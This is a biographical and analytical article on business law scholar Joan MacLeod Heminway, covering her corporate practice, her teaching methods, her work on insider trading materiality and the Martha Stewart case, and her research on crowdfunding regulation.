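# Joan MacLeod Heminway: from corporate practice to business law professor at the University of Tennessee

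## Education, law practice and academic career, 1982 to the present

Joan MacLeod Heminway is an American scholar of business law at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, whose law school is now the Winston College of Law. She has taught there since 2000, after almost fifteen years as a corporate lawyer in Boston. Her main subject is disclosure, meaning what companies and the people who run them have to tell investors. According to *Joan MacLeod Heminway*, a profile in the American Bar Association's magazine Business Law Today, her best-known writings are about crowdfunding and, before that, the insider trading and securities fraud cases against the television host and entrepreneur Martha Stewart. She also writes about corporate governance and, since 2026, how company boards use AI.

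Heminway studied history and international relations at Brown University, then returned to New York, her home city, for law school at New York University, according to *Spotlight* (2021), a newsletter from Teaching & Learning Innovation, the University of Tennessee's teaching centre. In *The Last Male Bastion*, Heminway (2011) dates her Brown A.B. to 1982 and her J.D. to 1985. The A.B. was magna cum laude, according to Coursalytics' *Joan Heminway*, a course directory's copy of her business school biography. The Pembroke Center's *Joan MacLeod Heminway ’83*, a page from a research centre at Brown, instead places her in the class of 1983.

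### Fifteen years of deals

During law school, Heminway worked as a legal assistant at a firm with a corporate practice and learned to draft board resolutions, the formal written record of what a company's directors decide. She recalled in Heminway and Narine's *Representing Entities* (2014), the edited transcript of a conference session, that this was useful because her first assignment as a lawyer was to draft and edit the board resolutions for a deal already under way.

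Heminway worked in the Boston office of Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, a large corporate law firm, from 1985 to 2000. She was a transactional lawyer, which means she planned deals and wrote the documents for them.

A public offering, the sale of shares to anyone who wants to buy, is an example of the work. Suppose a family-owned maker of bicycle parts wants to raise $50 million this way for a second factory. Its shares are securities, which are investment interests whose sale falls under securities law. Bonds are also securities, as are most contracts that promise investors a cut of the profits. Heminway (2013) states the basic rule in *How Congress Killed Investment Crowdfunding* that anyone who offers or sells a security must register it with federal or state authorities unless an exemption is available.

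Federal registration means filing detailed disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, before offering the shares. The bicycle company would have to describe its business, disclose its accounts, set out the main risks and explain how it will use the money. Investors, not the SEC, decide whether the shares are worth buying. The law tries to make sure they have the facts, and it holds people liable for misstating or hiding important ones.

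An exemption lets the company skip registration if it meets set conditions. If the bicycle company instead sold to a few pension funds and wealthy individuals, its lawyers could probably structure the sale as a private placement. That is quicker and cheaper, but the company couldn't raise money from the general public.

Either way, the company's board of directors has to approve the sale, so state corporate law applies as well as federal securities law. Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide attentively, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. If a director owns the land on which the new factory will stand, that director may have a conflict of interest, which the lawyer should address before the vote. The lawyer also drafts the disclosure document, questions managers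 about its contents, negotiates with the banks that will sell the shares and writes the board's resolutions.

At Skadden, Heminway worked on public offerings and private placements. She also worked on mergers and acquisitions, where the central document is the contract by which two companies combine or one buys the other; dispositions, in which a client sells a business; and restructurings, in which a client rearranges its debts or ownership. Much of her later research concerns the intersection of federal disclosure rules and state rules on directors' conduct.

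### Posts and public service

In 2000 Heminway left practice to teach full time at Tennessee. Teaching & Learning Innovation attributed the move to a "calling to teach". She was an associate professor in 2005, when AcademicKeys' *Who's Who in Law Academia* listed her, and a College of Law Distinguished Professor by 2011. She was the W.P. Toms Distinguished Professor of Law by the time the *Kentucky Law Journal* published her crowdfunding article in its 2013–14 volume, and the Rick Rose Distinguished Professor of Law by May 2021. She may have received each title somewhat earlier than these dates.

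In May 2021 she was also interim director of the college's Institute for Professional Leadership, which teaches law students about the traits, roles and methods of leaders. Doug Blaze, the institute's founder and former director, was then dean of the college for the second time, according to ThinkTennessee's *Prof. Doug Blaze*. The institute is now named after Pamela Reeves, the first woman judge on the federal district court for eastern Tennessee, as KnoxTNToday's *Pamela Reeves* reports. Heminway's biography still listed her as a Tennessee professor in August 2026, when she posted *Villanova Law Business Law Faculty Search* (2026), a hiring notice for another law school.

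Heminway has been a visiting professor at Boston College and Vanderbilt and has taught in study-abroad programmes in Brazil and England. She is a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws and influential summaries of existing law. In 2010–11 she was president of the Knoxville campus's Faculty Senate.

Heminway continued to work with practising lawyers after she left Skadden. The Tennessee Bar Association's *Faculty Profile* lists her as a former chair of the executive committee of its business law section, and of the corporate law committee in the Boston Bar Association's equivalent section. While she worked with the Tennessee section, it led the effort to adopt a new state statute on limited liability companies and to revise the state's corporation statute.

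She also regularly speaks at continuing education courses for lawyers. The Tennessee Bar Association lists 51 past courses under her name, though several entries are different tickets to the same event. The subjects include crypto bankruptcies, mindfulness, professional conduct as seen in the television series *Succession*, and Tennessee's law on benefit corporations, which are companies legally committed to some public benefit as well as to profit.

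Heminway has served as an expert witness and consultant on business entities, corporate finance and securities law. In her unpaid work, she has represented people seeking political asylum, clients in landlord-tenant appeals, and claimants in social security and disability cases, and has helped non-profit organisations to incorporate. The Association of American Law Schools gave her its outstanding mentor award in business associations for her help to other legal scholars. A friend who reported the award in Kentucky Business Entity Law's *Joan Heminway* (2017) called her "a force of nature" and said she was just as good a mentor to students.

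### Teaching the law as a deal lawyer uses it

Heminway regularly teaches business associations (the basic American course on partnerships, companies and the like), corporate finance, securities regulation and contract drafting. When she can, she also offers courses on animal law, cross-border transactions and leadership for lawyers, and she teaches business law to MBA students at the university's Haslam College of Business. She co-wrote two textbooks, *Business Enterprises* (third edition, 2016) and *Martha Stewart's Legal Troubles* (2006).

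She has written a good deal about her teaching, which clearly shows the influence of Skadden. Heminway (2013), in *Teaching Business Associations Law in the Evolving New Market Economy*, describes a basic course that spends at least the first two-thirds of the semester on choosing the legal form for a client's business. Students compare sole proprietorships, several kinds of partnership, limited liability companies and corporations, filling in a chart for each with a legal citation for every rule. She teaches the law this way because she used it this way as a transactional lawyer. A client who wants to open a restaurant with two friends, for example, asks which form to use, who will be liable for the debts and who gets to make decisions.

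The rest of the semester covers corporate law in more depth, including shareholder lawsuits, mergers, and how federal securities law affects the way companies are run. Heminway says she arranged the course to draw on her own strengths. Her colleague Paula Schaefer, a former business litigator, taught a version that covered somewhat different material. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, has since named Schaefer interim dean of the college from July 2026.

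The essay is partly a reply to the law professor David Carroll, who wrote in 1988 that he hated teaching the subject because it was impossibly broad. Carroll thought a teacher could cope by surveying the whole field thinly, building the course around managers' fiduciary duties, or rushing through the basics to reach the exciting modern regulation of public companies, at the risk of leaving students without a solid grounding. Heminway thought his complaint was still fair 25 years later. Her own course, which she compares to "drinking business entity law through a fire hose", starts as a survey and covers fiduciary duties for every legal form without being organised around them. In its overall breadth, it is closest to Carroll's third approach.

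She answers Carroll's worry about foundations by making the later topics repeat the earlier ones. One example is the derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the corporation's behalf, often against its own directors. Students learning the special procedure for these suits have to review fiduciary duties to see what the directors are accused of doing wrong.

Heminway also draws on law practice in her examinations. In the autumn of 2011 she introduced an oral midterm, which she later described in *Teaching Business Associations with Group Oral Midterms* (2015). Students take it in groups of three and brief Heminway, who plays a law firm partner or a judge about to talk to a client or to counsel. Junior lawyers do much the same thing in their first jobs, and she examines students together because those lawyers usually work with colleagues.

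Board resolutions, her first task at Skadden, became another teaching device. Heminway and Narine write that when she began teaching, she had not realised how many of her students approached the cases as future trial lawyers. They kept asking questions she had never had to think about, such as what it looks like when a court says that a board "took action", who is in the room, and what the court uses as evidence. She started showing them real resolutions simply so that they could follow the facts of the cases.

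Then she found that she had to explain why each paragraph was there. A resolution to pay a dividend, for example, exists because corporate law gives that decision to the board and limits when a company may pay. Explaining a dull form this way teaches the legal rule behind it, and sometimes accounting or investment banking as well. It also teaches drafting, since resolutions follow strict conventions and an inconsistent word can cause trouble. Heminway concedes that the method is easier for an instructor with fifteen years of boardroom experience, but she thinks one with less could pair up with a colleague or set a narrower exercise.

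She took the same approach to other documents. *Innovative Transactional Pedagogies* (Heminway, Woronoff and Johnson, 2011), published from a 2010 conference on teaching transactional law, discusses three methods, one of which is to teach corporate finance as a course in advanced contract drafting. She has also co-written a series of model documents for company acquisitions, with footnotes on the law and on drafting. She and J. Allen Roberts, who was at a law firm, intended their model in *Bills of Sale in Tennessee* (2008) for scholars, students and practising lawyers.

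Heminway's evidence in the 2013 essay that the course works is mostly her own experience. The course was optional, students considered her a demanding teacher, and her grades were lower than in some other courses. Even so, more students signed up in advance each year than the limit of 72 allowed, and they had to bid points for a place. Some wrote to her after the bar examination to say that the course had made it easier. This is decent evidence that students valued the course, but weaker evidence that they learned more than they would have from a conventional one, because she had no comparison group and the students had chosen to be there. She makes no larger claim, and offers the course as a source of ideas rather than a model to copy.

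In the essay, Heminway also describes being frustrated that the subject kept changing, which bears on her research. State legislatures kept creating new legal forms, such as the benefit corporation, and Congress kept using securities law to regulate the internal affairs of companies. Her examples include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, and the JOBS Act of 2012, which contains the federal crowdfunding law. The course had four hours of class a week, so every addition meant dropping something else.

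More recently, Heminway has drawn on other people's practice experience as well as her own in her teaching. By 2024, she had been out of full-time practice for 24 years, longer than she had been in it. In an article that year, she and Brian Krumm, who teaches in the college's legal clinics, describe how they separately came to invite business and legal experts from the campus and the city to help teach transactional law. According to the abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Teaching Transactional Business Law Through Campus And Community Partnerships*, this approach offers expertise that the professors lack and contact with real practice through guests and simulations. Heminway and Krumm expect such teaching to matter more as law schools prepare students for the NextGen bar examination, a redesigned test that gives more weight to practical skills.

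## Insider trading, disclosure and the Martha Stewart case, 2000 to 2010

Much of Heminway's writing in her first ten years at Tennessee concerns materiality. Whether a lie or an omission violates the antifraud rules of securities law often depends on whether the fact was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Heminway (2003) recalls in *Materiality Guidance in the Context of Insider Trading* that she and her colleagues at Skadden worked on "endless materiality analyses", and she thought the law gave lawyers too little help with them.

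### Disclose or abstain

Most American insider trading cases rest on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities but does not mention insider trading. The SEC first interpreted it to ban insider trading in 1961, when it found that a partner in a brokerage firm had violated the rule. A colleague who sat on a company's board had told him that the board had voted to cut the dividend, and he sold the company's shares before the news came out.

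Directors, officers and other insiders have a relationship of trust with the company's shareholders, so if they know something material that the public doesn't, they must either disclose it before they trade or not trade at all. The Supreme Court endorsed this "disclose or abstain" rule in 1980. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Court accepted in 1997, outsiders also commit fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. Someone who trades on a tip may also be liable if they knew or should have known that the tipper was breaching a duty.

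The Supreme Court set the test of materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder voting, and extended it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The Court also described a material fact as one likely to significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. A fact can be material without being likely to change the investor's decision.

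Under *Basic*, whether information about an uncertain event, such as a merger still under discussion, is material depends on both the probability of the event and its size. Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and a takeover would raise them to $60. If the takeover has a one in ten chance, the news is worth about $2 a share on average, or 5 per cent of the price. The Court did not say whether 5 per cent would be enough to make the news material. It rejected a simpler test that some lower courts had used, under which merger talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure.

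### The case for clearer guidance

Heminway uses two examples to show that this settles little. In the first, a computer company mistakenly overstates its assets by $6.8 million, or 2 per cent of the total. Before the company corrects the figure, its chief financial officer, who knows or should know about the mistake, sells shares. Accountants had commonly treated errors below 5 per cent as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious. In 1999, however, the SEC's staff told companies not to rely on a percentage alone, and listed other considerations without saying how much weight to give each.

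Her second example is based on Sara Lee's takeover of the coffee company Chock Full o'Nuts. A company secretly rejects a bid of $10.50 a share, 79 per cent above the market price. Five months later, three of its directors buy shares. When the bidder reveals its old offers, the price rises from $6 to $9 in two days. The information looks important in hindsight, but the directors had to judge a rejected offer without knowing whether it would be revived. Courts sometimes treat an insider's decision to trade as a sign that the information was material, which doesn't help a lawyer advising the insider before the trade.

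Heminway compares materiality to the Sorting Hat in the Harry Potter books, which assigns every new pupil to a house and is never wrong. The law treats every fact as either material or immaterial, but in practice lawyers often conclude that a fact is "possibly material". This is a particular problem in insider trading, because an insider who wants to sell a few shares must identify everything material that the public doesn't know, without the list of required disclosures that a company has when it registers a public offering.

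She argues that the uncertainty hurts shareholders because companies put off worthwhile transactions, lose managers' time and pay legal fees. Vague law also makes weak lawsuits harder to dismiss early, so defendants settle, which encourages more suits. Of the 224 securities class actions that investors filed in 2002, 58 included insider trading claims. One study she cites found that about 80 per cent of federal securities class actions settled. When the company pays, its current shareholders bear the cost, and some of them get nothing back.

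Her remedy is guidance on particular subjects, preferably from the SEC. She models it on a rule about disclosing lawsuits. At the time, that rule let a company leave out most damages claims worth no more than 10 per cent of its current assets, but required it to disclose certain other suits, such as material ones brought against it by its own directors. For insider trading, the guidance would be based on how a type of information affects the company's finances and operations, and how old the information is. It could include presumptions that some facts are material or immaterial, and list what would rebut them. In a few areas it could set fixed rules.

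In 2000 the SEC had already acknowledged that materiality judgments can be difficult but rejected both a bright-line test and an exclusive list of material items. Precise rules can help dishonest insiders trade without liability and can fail to cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Heminway accepts that people would exploit loopholes but thinks careful drafting could limit them. Other scholars had pointed out that most decided cases involved plainly important information. She answers that decided cases exclude the many suits that settle.

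That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how often defendants settle because materiality rules are vague. They also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, and her figures can't separate these causes. She is more persuasive on the planning problem, where the two examples show directly what a lawyer couldn't tell a client.

### Stewart's ImClone shares

On 27 December 2001 Martha Stewart sold 3,928 shares in ImClone Systems, a biotechnology company that was waiting to hear whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would accept its application for a cancer drug, Erbitux. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2003), ImClone's chief executive, Samuel Waksal, had learned privately the day before that the FDA would not accept it.

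Waksal and Stewart were friends and shared a broker, Peter Bacanovic of Merrill Lynch. Hall (2006) recounts the trial evidence in the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Martha Stewart and Peter Bacanovic*. That morning Waksal's daughter sold about 40,000 ImClone shares, and Waksal tried to move about 80,000 of his own into her account for sale. Bacanovic, who was on holiday, told his assistant, Douglas Faneuil, to let Stewart know. When she telephoned on her way to Mexico, Faneuil told her that Waksal was trying to sell. She asked for the price and told him to sell all her shares, which brought in about $230,000.

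ImClone announced the FDA's decision after the market closed the next day. The shares fell 16 per cent on the following trading day, and the SEC calculated that Stewart had avoided a loss of $45,673.

The SEC alleged that Stewart had been tipped that the Waksals were selling their shares, not that anyone had told her about the FDA's decision. The agency argued that news of the sales was material in itself because investors would take it as a sign of pessimism inside ImClone, and it noted that The Wall Street Journal ran a regular column on insiders' trades. The argument is plausible, though executives also sell shares to pay taxes or buy houses. The SEC relied on Bacanovic's duty to Merrill Lynch, whose policies forbade employees to reveal clients' orders, and did not claim that Stewart was an ImClone insider.

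Stewart told investigators that she and Bacanovic had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. The SEC called this a fabricated alibi and sued both of them for insider trading in June 2003. Federal prosecutors indicted them at the same time for the alleged cover-up, but not for insider trading. The US attorney in charge had called an insider trading charge on these facts "unprecedented", according to Moohr's *What the Martha Stewart Case Tells Us About White Collar Criminal Law* (2006).

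The indictment also contained an unusual count of securities fraud. Stewart had publicly denied wrongdoing three times in June 2002, and prosecutors said she did so to prop up the shares of her company, Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia. In the Associated Press report *Prosecutors try risky legal move against Stewart, say experts*, McClam (2003) described this as charging her with a crime simply for declaring her innocence. The trial judge, Miriam Goldman Cedarbaum, acquitted her on that count on 27 February 2004, before the jury could consider it.

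In March the jury convicted Stewart of conspiracy, making false statements and obstructing an agency proceeding. The judge sentenced her to five months in prison and five months of home confinement, and fined her $30,000. The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2006. That August she settled the civil case for about $195,000, which covered the loss she had avoided, interest, and the maximum penalty of three times that loss (SEC, 2006). She also accepted a five-year ban on serving as a director of a public company. She settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ever decided whether the sale was illegal insider trading.

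### Was Stewart singled out?

Heminway first wrote about the case in April 2003, before anyone had charged Stewart. In *Save Martha Stewart?* (Heminway, 2003), she used the investigation to look for features of insider trading law that allow selective enforcement, and for biases that might affect whom the authorities pursue. The SEC, which brings civil cases, and the Justice Department, which brings criminal ones, enforce a prohibition that Congress never defined, so officials have a good deal of room to choose their targets. Moohr cites the article for the suggestion that the authorities might have targeted Stewart because she was a woman.

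Moohr instead stresses Stewart's fame. Declining to charge her would have looked like a favour to the rich and famous, and charging a celebrity gives prosecutors far more publicity, and so more deterrence, than charging an unknown investor. The SEC openly treated her position as relevant. When the SEC (2003) announced its lawsuit, its enforcement director, Stephen Cutler, said insider trading was worse when the trader ran a public company.

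We can't tell from one case which of these explanations is right. To show sex bias, we would need to find men who received similar tips, avoided similar losses and were left alone. Waksal, who went to prison for more than seven years, isn't a useful comparison because he knew the FDA's decision and ran the company. Heminway's structural point, that a vaguer offence makes it harder to check whether officials apply it evenly, is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The guidance she proposed in her other 2003 article would reduce officials' discretion, though they would still have to choose which of many clear violations to pursue.

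### Lying about personal facts

The securities fraud count raised a different problem because Stewart's statements were about her own sale of another company's shares. Investors in Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia still had good reason to care. Its prospectus had warned that damage to her reputation would hurt the business, and its share price fell from $19.01 to $12.55 in less than three weeks that June as news of the investigations spread.

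Heminway (2006), in *Martha Stewart Saved!*, examined when insiders violate Rule 10b-5 by misrepresenting personal facts or failing to disclose them. The distinction matters because, under *Basic*, silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. A seriously ill founder may therefore be able to say nothing, but one who claims to be in perfect health has made a false statement. Even then, it is securities fraud only if the statement is material, is sufficiently connected to someone's purchase or sale of securities, and is made with the required intent (scienter).

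In *United States v. Stewart*, Cedarbaum (2004) decided only the last of these. Assuming that Stewart's statements were false, she held that no reasonable juror could find beyond reasonable doubt that Stewart had made them to influence the market in her company's shares. Prosecutors had no evidence that Stewart had expressed concern about the share price at the time, and she might equally have wanted to protest her innocence or reassure advertisers. The third statement came closest to showing that intent because Stewart read it to securities analysts and investors, but it was a short part of a long presentation and repeated what she had already said.

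Cedarbaum expressly left open whether the statements were material and whether they had the necessary connection with a purchase or sale. The acquittal therefore gives executives less protection than it might seem. A prosecutor with an email in which a chief executive worried about the share price could bring a similar case, and a civil plaintiff would face a lower standard of proof.

The casebook *Martha Stewart's Legal Troubles* (2006) examines these elements in detail. Heminway contributed a chapter on whether the alleged misstatements were material, and Donald Langevoort, another securities law scholar, wrote one on scienter. The book also covers the judge's omission of the "in connection with" question.

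### Is the reasonable investor a woman?

Securities fraud law relies on a hypothetical "reasonable investor," and in 2009 Heminway asked whether that investor is a woman. *Female Investors and Securities Fraud* draws on research into how men and women invest. It finds that they behave differently and get different results, and that the typical female investor is closer to the reasonable investor than the typical male investor is. It concludes that existing law protects women relatively well, though incompletely, and men less well.

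This reverses the usual expectation that a legal standard will fit men better. It also illustrates Heminway's complaint about materiality, because a test built around one kind of investor may neglect facts that matter to others. But average differences between the sexes are a poor guide to any particular investor, and critics of this kind of research object that it often presents modest, overlapping differences as part of women's nature. The finding is more useful as a reason to ask whom the standard leaves out than as a basis for separate rules. Heminway treats it as part of a continuing discussion about when to change investor protection to help anyone the law underprotects.

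### The courts keep the flexible test

The Supreme Court has since moved further from the precision Heminway wanted. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy for not disclosing reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that such reports could be material only if they were statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected that bright-line rule and reaffirmed *Basic*. Madden (2015) complained that the decision left a "fundamental void" in the definition of materiality.

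Heminway used the Stewart case again in 2009 to identify unclear parts of insider trading law. After Congress passed the STOCK Act of 2012, which confirmed that the insider trading ban applies to its own members, she repeated her call for guidance in *Just Do It! Specific Rulemaking on Materiality Guidance in Insider Trading*. This time she asked the courts to act if the SEC would not.

The best answer to Heminway may be the compromise in *The Reasonable Investor of Federal Securities Law* (Rose, 2017). Rose agrees that the standard creates costly uncertainty, more than the "reasonable person" standard does in accident law, but looks for ways to reduce those costs while keeping the standard flexible. Pino (2020) would go further than Heminway and have Congress define insider trading by statute. He argues that people risk prison under the present law without clear notice of what it forbids,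 while some fairly obvious wrongdoing still goes unpunished.

Other parts of the offence also remain unsettled. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court confirmed that an insider who tips a relative or friend who then trades can be liable even without receiving money for the tip. *Tipper/Tippee Insider Trading as Unlawful Deceptive Conduct* (Heminway, 2018) considers the harder case of an insider who tips a stranger. In 2021 the SEC raised another question about materiality when it sued Matthew Panuwat for using confidential news about one company to trade another's securities.

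## Crowdfunding and securities law, 2011 to the present

Heminway's work on crowdfunding grew out of her teaching. Around 2007 she learned of SellaBand and Slicethepie, websites where music fans helped pay for albums, and thought this sounded like a sale of securities. She used both sites in her securities regulation exam in the spring of 2008. As Heminway recalls in *How Congress Killed Investment Crowdfunding*, an entrepreneur wrote to her in January 2010 after finding a video of one of her lectures. He wanted to start a website where people could fund businesses with a social purpose and get a small share of the profits or revenue. He urged her to write about the law because nobody else he had contacted both understood the business model and was interested in the legal side.

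In *Proceed at Your Peril* (2011), Heminway and Shelden Ryan Hoffman argue that some crowdfunding involves selling securities, that registering them costs too much for the small businesses that might use crowdfunding, and that the SEC should create a new exemption for these businesses.

### When a contributor becomes an investor

Crowdfunding means raising small sums over the internet from many people. Whether securities law applies depends on what they get in return. Bradford (2011), in *Crowdfunding and the Federal Securities Laws*, concludes that people who donate money, or who pay for a reward or a product in advance, are not buying securities. People who lend at interest probably are, and people who receive a stake in the business usually are.

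A promised share of profits usually makes the arrangement an investment contract, a type of security listed in the federal statutes. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a company that sold strips of Florida orange grove and offered to tend them for the buyers. Under its definition, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and are led to expect profits solely from the efforts of others.

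One of Heminway's examples is a fashion designer who asks the public for money in units of $10 to pay for her first collection, and promises funders a share of the profits in proportion to their contributions. She is selling securities because the funders invest money, however little, in a common enterprise and expect profits from her work. The enterprise is common because she pools their contributions and they all do well or badly together. The profits depend on her work because the funders have no say in the business. She would not be selling securities if she sent each funder a scarf instead of a share of the profits.

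The expectation of profit is the part of the *Howey* test most open to dispute here. Someone who puts in $10 may mainly want to help, whereas the buyers in *Howey* were attracted only by the return. In *To Be or Not to Be (a Security)*, a 2013 article about businesses with a social purpose, Heminway accepts that this leaves some room for argument. But courts have generally read the test broadly enough to cover profit-sharing in such businesses, so a lawyer could not safely tell the designer to go ahead.

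Heminway calls this sort of interest "unequity." It is a short-term share of profits or revenue with no vote on how the business is run and, unlike a loan, no right to repayment. Several websites were already offering unequity illegally, without registering it. She thinks many observers missed the violation because the sites weren't selling ordinary shares or bonds.

### An exemption for small sums

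Thomas (2014), in *Making Equity Crowdfunding Work for the Unaccredited Crowd*, puts the average cost of registration at $2.5 million initially and $1.5 million a year afterwards. If the designer needs $50,000, that initial cost is fifty times what she is trying to raise. Companies that register are usually much larger than hers, so she might pay less than average, but she would still need lawyers and accountants. The exemptions available in 2011 didn't help either, because they didn't let a company appeal to the general public over the internet.

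Heminway and Hoffman wanted the SEC to use Section 3(b) of the Securities Act of 1933, which let the agency exempt offerings of up to $5 million if it found that registration was unnecessary to protect investors, because the sums were small or the offering was limited. The SEC could have done this without a new statute. Heminway and Hoffman set out principles for the exemption, a process for designing it and its main possible terms.

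Bradford's proposal from the same year shows how light such an exemption could be. It would cap the amount a business could raise at $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Each investor could put in up to $500 or 2 per cent of annual income, whichever was greater. The offering would have to be on a website that gave no investment advice and required investors to complete some simple education first. The antifraud rules would still apply.

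Bradford also gives an example of why regulators might worry. Two advertising executives asked the public online for $300 million to buy the Pabst Brewing Company, promising each contributor a certificate of ownership and beer equal in value to the contribution. They reportedly received $200 million in pledges in six months before the SEC stopped them, and their lawyer said it was only an experiment.

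### What Congress passed

President Obama backed a crowdfunding exemption in the autumn of 2011. Both houses of Congress passed the CROWDFUND Act in March 2012, and he signed it in April.

Under the Act, a company can raise up to $1 million in any 12 months without registration. It must sell through a registered broker or a funding portal, a new type of intermediary that may host offerings but may not give investment advice, solicit purchases or hold investors' money. The intermediary must run background checks on the company's directors, officers and largest shareholders. It must also have investors answer questions to show they understand the risks, and make sure the company receives nothing until the offering reaches its target.

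The company has to disclose information in eight categories:

- its name, legal status and address
- its directors, officers and largest shareholders
- its business and business plan
- its financial condition
- what it will do with the money
- the target amount and the deadline
- the price of the securities, or how it will set the price
- its ownership and capital structure

An independent accountant has to review the financial statements if the company wants to raise more than $100,000, and the Act requires a full audit above $500,000. Investors can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission. To avoid liability, the company has to prove that it did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Investors don't have to prove intent, as they would under Rule 10b-5.

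Each investor is also limited in how much they can put into crowdfunding in 12 months. If "either" annual income or net worth is below $100,000, the limit is $2,000 or 5 per cent of income or net worth, whichever is greater. If "either" is $100,000 or more, the limit is 10 per cent, up to $100,000.

An investor with an income of $60,000 and a net worth of $150,000 falls under the 5 per cent limit based on income but the 10 per cent limit based on net worth, an ambiguity that Heminway pointed out in a footnote. It is also unclear whether the percentage applies to income or net worth. Depending on the reading, this investor could invest up to $3,000, $6,000, $7,500 or $15,000.

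### Why Heminway blamed Congress

The SEC missed the Act's 270-day deadline and did not propose rules until October 2013, in a 585-page document. Many people blamed the agency for the delay and the expense of the scheme. Heminway replied that the SEC had mostly filled in details that the Act required, and that its own additions were minor. She quoted a lawyer, William Carleton, who said that Congress had written "a mini-registration law" when it could have told the SEC to design an exemption.

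Her explanation starts with the $1 million cap, which she thought was high for an untested market. Once Congress had chosen it, members worried that ordinary people would lose serious money, so they added investor limits, compulsory intermediaries, detailed disclosure and the new liability rule. They acted quickly, under political pressure and with little expertise in corporate finance. With a lower cap, they might not have needed so many protections. Stuart Cohn, another law professor, had suggested that an exemption for offerings of up to $250,000 would have covered many, if not most, of the businesses that wanted one.

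She partly blames the SEC for how this happened. The agency had been so reluctant to create an exemption that supporters of crowdfunding went to Congress instead.

Much of the cost of the protections is the same however little a company raises. Sherwood Neiss, an advocate of crowdfunding, warned in 2014 that raising $100,000 might cost $39,000. Thomas thought that using the exemption might cost more than $100,000. Neiss also noted that the thresholds for accountants' reviews and audits gave companies a reason to ask for more than they needed. A business that wanted $60,000 could ask for $99,000 and still stay below the first threshold. One entrepreneur thought that starting a portal would cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the Act barred portals from earning fees for investment advice.

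Heminway expected many companies to choose Rule 506 instead. Another part of the JOBS Act had required the SEC to let companies advertise Rule 506 offerings to anyone, as long as they sold only to accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and wealthy people. The best businesses might therefore raise money from the wealthy and leave the public with the rest, the opposite of what Congress intended. Parsont (2014), in *Crowdfunding*, also compared the two routes on cost, access to investors and the protection they offer.

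These were predictions, since no company had yet used the exemption, and Heminway acknowledged that estimates of its costs and benefits were conjectural. Many of the people she cited also had a commercial interest in rules that cost less to follow. But her main legal point, about where the requirements came from, didn't depend on the estimates, because anyone could check it against the Act.

Some critics wanted Congress to pass another statute. At a U.S. House hearing, the chair presented a draft bill by Republican congressman Patrick McHenry as a way to fix the Senate's "burdensome statutory missteps". Heminway opposed another statute because Congress would be balancing the same costs and benefits again. She wanted the SEC to implement the Act and then add a second, cheaper exemption with much lower caps for companies and investors. Alternatively, the SEC could decide that unequity was not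 a security and leave it to consumer protection law.

Her proposal relied on an agency that, by her own account, had resisted crowdfunding from the start, and she conceded that the political will might be lacking. Her argument for low caps is better than her argument about who would adopt them. A cap of a few hundred dollars limits an investor's losses even if the disclosure is poor, and it costs the company very little.

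### Too little protection?

The Consumer Federation of America (2014), an association of nearly 300 consumer groups, complained to the SEC that the same proposed rules were too weak. It accused the agency of deciding that Congress's protections were too expensive and then writing some of them "out of existence". Heminway had said the SEC mostly followed Congress's instructions.

Both descriptions are partly right. The SEC kept the structure of the Act, but where the wording was unclear it often chose the reading that cost companies less. For example, it proposed to apply the 10 per cent investment limit if either income or net worth reached $100,000, and to take the percentage of whichever was larger. The Consumer Federation of America described a retiree with $25,000 a year in social security and $100,000 in savings. The retiree could put $10,000 into start-ups under the SEC's reading, but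 only $2,000 under the strictest reading.

The Federation worried about losses and cited a study of more than 2,000 companies that had each received at least $1 million in venture funding. Almost three-quarters of them later failed. Crowdfunded companies might do worse, since many would be unable to raise money elsewhere. Even if a company succeeded, later sales of shares to insiders could dilute small investors' stakes, and those investors might find no buyers for their shares. Mercer Bullard, who founded the investor group Fund Democracy, also asked the SEC to apply the 5 per cent limit whenever either figure was below $100,000.

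The Federation and Heminway agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. The Federation accepted that proper protection might make crowdfunding too expensive to survive, but thought the SEC had no right to respond by weakening it. Heminway's low caps would address the Federation's concern about ruinous losses. They would do less to prevent fraud or dilution, which can take $100,000 from a thousand small investors as easily as from one large one.

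### A patchwork

In *Securities Crowdfunding And Investor Protection* (2016), Heminway looked at crowdfunding law as a whole and found that the rules had developed in a path-dependent way. They shared some features, such as limits on offerings and investments, but otherwise varied a good deal. Heminway then turned to the resale of crowdfunded shares in *Selling Crowdfunded Equity* (2017).

The broadest of these articles, *The Legal Regulation of U.S. Crowdfunding* (Heminway, 2017), is a report for an international congress of comparative lawyers. In it, Heminway calls American law on crowdfunding "neither well calibrated nor holistic". Apart from the securities legislation, regulators had only extended old rules to cover it. Different rules apply depending on whether funders expect nothing, a product or a financial return. If the fashion designer collected $10 from someone, the rules would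 depend on whether she offered thanks, a scarf or a share of her profits.

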